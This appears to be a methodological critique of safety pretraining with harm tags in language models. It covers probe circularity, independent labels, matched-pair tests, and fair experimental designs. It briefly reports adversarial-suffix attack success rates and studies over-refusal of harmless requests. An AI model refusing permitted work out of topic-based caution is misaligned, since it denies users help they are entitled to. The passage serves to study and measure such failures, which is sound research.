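The error bands in the plot probably understate the uncertainty. According to the caption, they cover five training runs, but the appendix refers to five seeds. Pretraining one model took about 5,000 GPU hours, so the researchers most likely repeated the probe five times rather than the pretraining.

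The choice of the final layer also makes the result less surprising. Apart from a normalisation step, a model calculates the tag's score directly from the final activations $\mathbf{h}$:

$$s_{\text{tag}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{tag}} \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The model computes the tag's logit as a weighted sum of its final-layer activations, and a linear probe on that layer computes its score the same way. Any model that predicts the tag well must therefore have a final layer from which a linear probe can recover much of the same information. The cleaner separation may be a by-product of predicting the tag. Probing a middle layer would show more about whether the model also uses the distinction elsewhere.

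A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini assigned the probe's labels using the same 0-to-5 rubric that the tags depend on. A model that learned what GPT-4o-mini would flag would do at least as well on this test as one that learned what people mean by harm. So the result is good evidence that early tags teach the rubric, but it doesn't show whether the model also learned the rubric's mistakes.

### Labels from outside the tagging process

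The sentence-label recipe is circular in the same way, because Detoxify both produced the labels and scored the output. Scoring with another classifier helps only if its mistakes differ from Detoxify's.

When Welbl and colleagues filtered model output, they used one toxicity classifier as the filter and another, Perspective, for grading. But both classifiers had learned from ratings of online comments, so the researchers also asked people to rate the output. In one comparison, they prompted the model with tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English.

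| Model and measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Ordinary model, human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest data filter, Perspective | 22% | 14% |
| Strictest data filter, human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The Perspective rows give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. The human rows give average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two measures can only be used to compare dialects, not to compare Perspective with the human raters. Perspective scores differed clearly between the dialects and human ratings did not, although 100 samples per group may have been too few to detect a small difference.

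Another language model given the same written definition won't necessarily provide a useful check either. Mendu and colleagues ran their prompt for detecting Toxic pages on several models and compared the results with expert labels. GPT-4 Omni found 79 percent of the Toxic pages, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55 percent, and Gemma 2 27B found 23 percent. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Omni's precision was 87 percent on the researchers' own test set and 72 percent on a set that OpenAI had labelled for its moderation research.

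For an independent test, people should label the texts according to the concept the developer intended, without seeing the scorer's output. The texts also should not have been used to train the scorer. This rules out testing the tags of Maini and colleagues on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, or on Jigsaw's comments, because they trained their embedding classifiers partly on 3,000 toxic examples from each.

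Human labels also contain errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was only 0.49 in Welbl and colleagues' study. Several people should rate each text, and the developer should report disputed texts separately instead of assigning them to one class.

A random sample is also an inefficient test. If the intended concept and the rubric agree on 97 percent of texts, only about 30 texts in a sample of 1,000 can show which one the model learned. It is better to write texts on which the two disagree.

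### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* consists of two texts that are as similar as possible except for the property being tested.

| Pair | What it separates |
|---|---|
| A slur aimed at a neighbour, and the same slur quoted in a complaint about it | Vocabulary from intent |
| A threat, and a news report of the threat | Topic from intent |
| A polite scam, and a rude refusal to fall for it | Rudeness from intent |
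| A harmless post in two dialects or languages | Dialect or language from harm |
| A harmless post laid out as a forum thread and as a newspaper comment | Website from harm |

The scam and the refusal differ in two respects on purpose, so that a "rude words" rule and an "intent" rule give opposite answers.

For scattered tags, the test consists of reading the probability that the tag comes next, at several points after the words that differ. Both texts should have the same number of tokens at those points, because missing tags lower the probability as a text gets longer. If the insertion rate is $r$ and the tag's probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the earlier formula for the odds of harm gives

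$$\frac{O_A}{O_B} = \frac{p_A\,(r - p_B)}{p_B\,(r - p_A)}$$

The effect of missing tags cancels out. If the "good" and "bad" labels come before the text, the developer can instead compute each text's probability after each label and compare the ratio of the two probabilities across texts. The overall shares of the two labels then also cancel out.

The table shows invented tag probabilities for two models, at an insertion rate of 5 percent.

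| Text | "Rude words" model | "Intent" model |
|---|---|---|
| Polite scam: "Good morning, this is your bank. Could you kindly tell me your PIN?" | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Rude scam: "This is your bank, you deaf old bat. Tell me your damn PIN." | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Polite refusal: "I'm sorry, but I never tell my PIN to anyone who rings." | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rude refusal: "Piss off, you thieving bastard. You're not getting my damn PIN." | 2.9% | 0.3% |

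Both models look right if the test contains only rude scams and polite refusals. The polite scam and the rude refusal show the difference. SafeBeam would tend to steer the "rude words" model away from the refusal and towards the scam.

The odds ratios measure each property separately. In the "rude words" model, making the refusal rude multiplies the odds of harm by about 33, while turning the polite refusal into a polite scam doesn't change them. In the "intent" model, rudeness multiplies the odds by about 3, and the change to a scam multiplies them by about 53. A small effect of rudeness is reasonable, because rude text is harmful more often.

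A single pair is weak evidence because one odd word could determine the result. If a property has no effect, the expected text should have the higher tag probability in about half of the pairs. With 100 independent pairs, chance alone would usually give between 40 and 60, so 80 would be convincing evidence of an effect.

Comparing languages takes an extra step because translations differ in length and in how rude they sound. The developer can have native speakers write scams and refusals in each language, then measure the gap in odds between the two within that language. If the gap is much smaller in Spanish than in English, the concept hasn't transferred well. If Spanish scams and refusals both get higher odds than the English ones, the model may associate Spanish itself with harm.

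### Testing an untrained model

Pairs can contain giveaways that their writer didn't notice. One way to check is to train a probe on the activations of a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about harm, so if the probe separates the texts, it must be using their words or structure.

In the exploratory study *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints. At each one, they calculated the direction from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and used it as a probe. The probe's AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training.

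They then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, which lowered the AUC at early checkpoints to between 0.6 and 0.8. In another test, they made the harmless prompts by copying the harmful ones and replacing the harmful content while keeping the structure. The AUC of the untrained model fell to between 0.5 and 0.7. Paraphrasing the harmless copies raised the AUC at early checkpoints again, presumably because the two groups now differed in structure.

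These results come from one model and an informal report, but they are a good reason to be careful with high AUC values. Comparing two trained models, as Sam and colleagues did, is less prone to this problem because both models are given the same texts. Even so, one model could be better at picking up vocabulary rather than harm.

### Refusals of harmless requests

If a model has learned a topic instead of an intent, it will probably refuse harmless questions about that topic. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection about sensitive or controversial subjects. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal, and they describe the safety-pretrained model as more helpful on these requests.

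GPT-4o-mini had also scored the sample used to train the scorers, but this matters less here because recognising a refusal is much easier than recognising harm. The small size of the test is a bigger concern. If two models each refused about 10 percent of 300 requests, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so a modest increase in refusals could go unnoticed.

The overall refusal rate also doesn't show which concept of harm a model learned. Two models could have the same rate even if one refuses a few requests on every subject and the other refuses only questions about drugs. Sorting the refusals by subject and wording would distinguish them. Each harmless request should also have a harmful counterpart, since a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on PHTest.

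Safety pretraining combined several kinds of data, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tags alone. Tags could have increased refusals while the rewritten lessons reduced them.

### Text by and about particular groups

Welbl and colleagues' filtering raised the loss more on text about women than on text about men, which shows how a scorer's mistakes can make a model worse at predicting text about particular groups. Without filtering, their model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412.

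The damage from filtering didn't depend on how well the model had predicted text about a group before. Without filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68, but filtering worsened its predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. Text in African-American English, by contrast, made up only 0.07 percent of the corpus and was harder to predict even before filtering.

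These models were trained on filtered data rather than tagged data. Tagged text stays in the corpus, so a model's loss on it may hardly change when no label is given. The bias is more likely to appear when a developer asks for "good" text, where loss is a poor way to detect it. Welbl and colleagues proved a related result for filters on a model's output. If a filter always accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs, it can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$, so even a badly biased filter can have almost no effect on the loss.

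The same reasoning applies to an ideal model trained on labels. Asking for "good" text changes its loss per token on a document $x$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{p(\text{good})}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, 92.45 percent of documents were "good", but the scorer wrongly flagged half of the harmless documents about some group. If nothing in those documents shows which half it flagged, the loss on a 200-token document rises by only $\log_2(0.9245/0.5)/200 \approx 0.004$ bits per token, but the model writes about the group only roughly half as often.

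A better test is to generate several thousand texts after the "good" label and several thousand without a label, then compare how often each group appears. Human raters should also check how the texts portray each group, because a group could appear at the normal rate but only in connection with crime or discrimination.

### How exposure alone sharpens the concept

A tagged model may represent harm clearly just because it has read a lot of harmful text. Li and colleagues studied this effect without tags by varying the share of 4chan text in pretraining.

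They started with tiny models that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, so several features had to share directions. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

When a feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As the researchers added examples of the feature, its entanglement fell towards that of the other features, about 0.8. If toxicity were highly entangled with a harmless topic in a language model, suppressing one would also suppress the other.

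In the language models, the researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a small component that moves information between token positions. Each probe predicted whether people had rated ToxiGen statements as toxic. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one with none. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The average gain was small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which the researchers used for steering.

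This is a more independent test than Sam and colleagues' probe, since people supplied the labels and the test statements didn't come from 4chan. It still doesn't show that the model learned a pure concept of toxicity. The researchers also trained probes on Jigsaw's comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the one pretrained partly on 4chan text. But the first list also included "Gay", and the second included "Jew" and "Jews". These associations may come from the comments rather than from pretraining.

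The table shows how the models behaved when the researchers pushed the activations away from toxicity. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10 percent 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
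| 10 percent 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10 percent 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With strong steering, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean one, but it also predicted ordinary text much worse. Weak steering is a fairer test because it lowered toxicity substantially and hardly affected the loss. The 4chan model's advantage under adversarial suffixes was less certain. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the clean one, but with only 200 prompts, this difference can't be reliably distinguished from chance.

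Li and colleagues also tested the toxicity phrases that Prabhumoye and colleagues put in front of their samples. When asked for non-toxic text, the model trained with these phrases scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, but 30.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, barely better than the clean model without steering. Li and colleagues don't specify whether this model also trained on 4chan text. Training a model on the 4chan text with tags would show whether tags have any effect beyond that of exposure to the text.

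### A fair comparison of two tag designs

To compare two designs, such as tags at random positions and tags after each sentence, a developer should change only that choice and train these models:

| Model | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Design A and design B | The effect of the choice itself |
| The same text without tags | The effect of exposure to harmful text |
| Tags on randomly chosen passages | The effect of extra tokens that carry no information about harm |
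| Tags shuffled among passages from the same website | How much the model could learn from the website alone |

The random tags should have the same number, positions and form as the real ones. If they reduce harmful output as much as real tags do, the reduction has nothing to do with the concept of harm. Random tags also help to evaluate SafeBeam because they give it almost no useful signal. Any improvement over ordinary sampling must then come mostly from beam search itself. If tags shuffled within websites work as well as real ones, the model may have learned little more than which sites are bad.

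All models should be trained on the same text in the same order. Tags add tokens, so it is better to fix the number of ordinary tokens and report the extra computation than to fix the total, which would leave less text to learn from in designs with more tags. The instruction data should also be the same apart from the tags, and each model's instruction data should be tagged in the same way as its pretraining data.

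The tests should cover matched pairs, harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, how often groups appear, and general ability. The developer should choose the tests before seeing any results and run every model with both ordinary sampling and its special decoding method.

Several training runs of each design are needed to tell a real difference from luck. If the attack success rate typically varies by 3 points between runs, three runs give a margin of error of about 7 points, and five runs give about 4. Starting each group of models from the same initial weights may reduce this variation.

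This experiment can be done with fairly little compute. Each of Li and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models took less than 12 hours on 16 H100s, or under 192 GPU hours. Training five such models five times each would take at most 4,800 GPU hours, about as much as one of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs. But small models may rely on rude words where larger ones recognise intent, so the developer should repeat the matched-pair test on at least one larger model before choosing a design.
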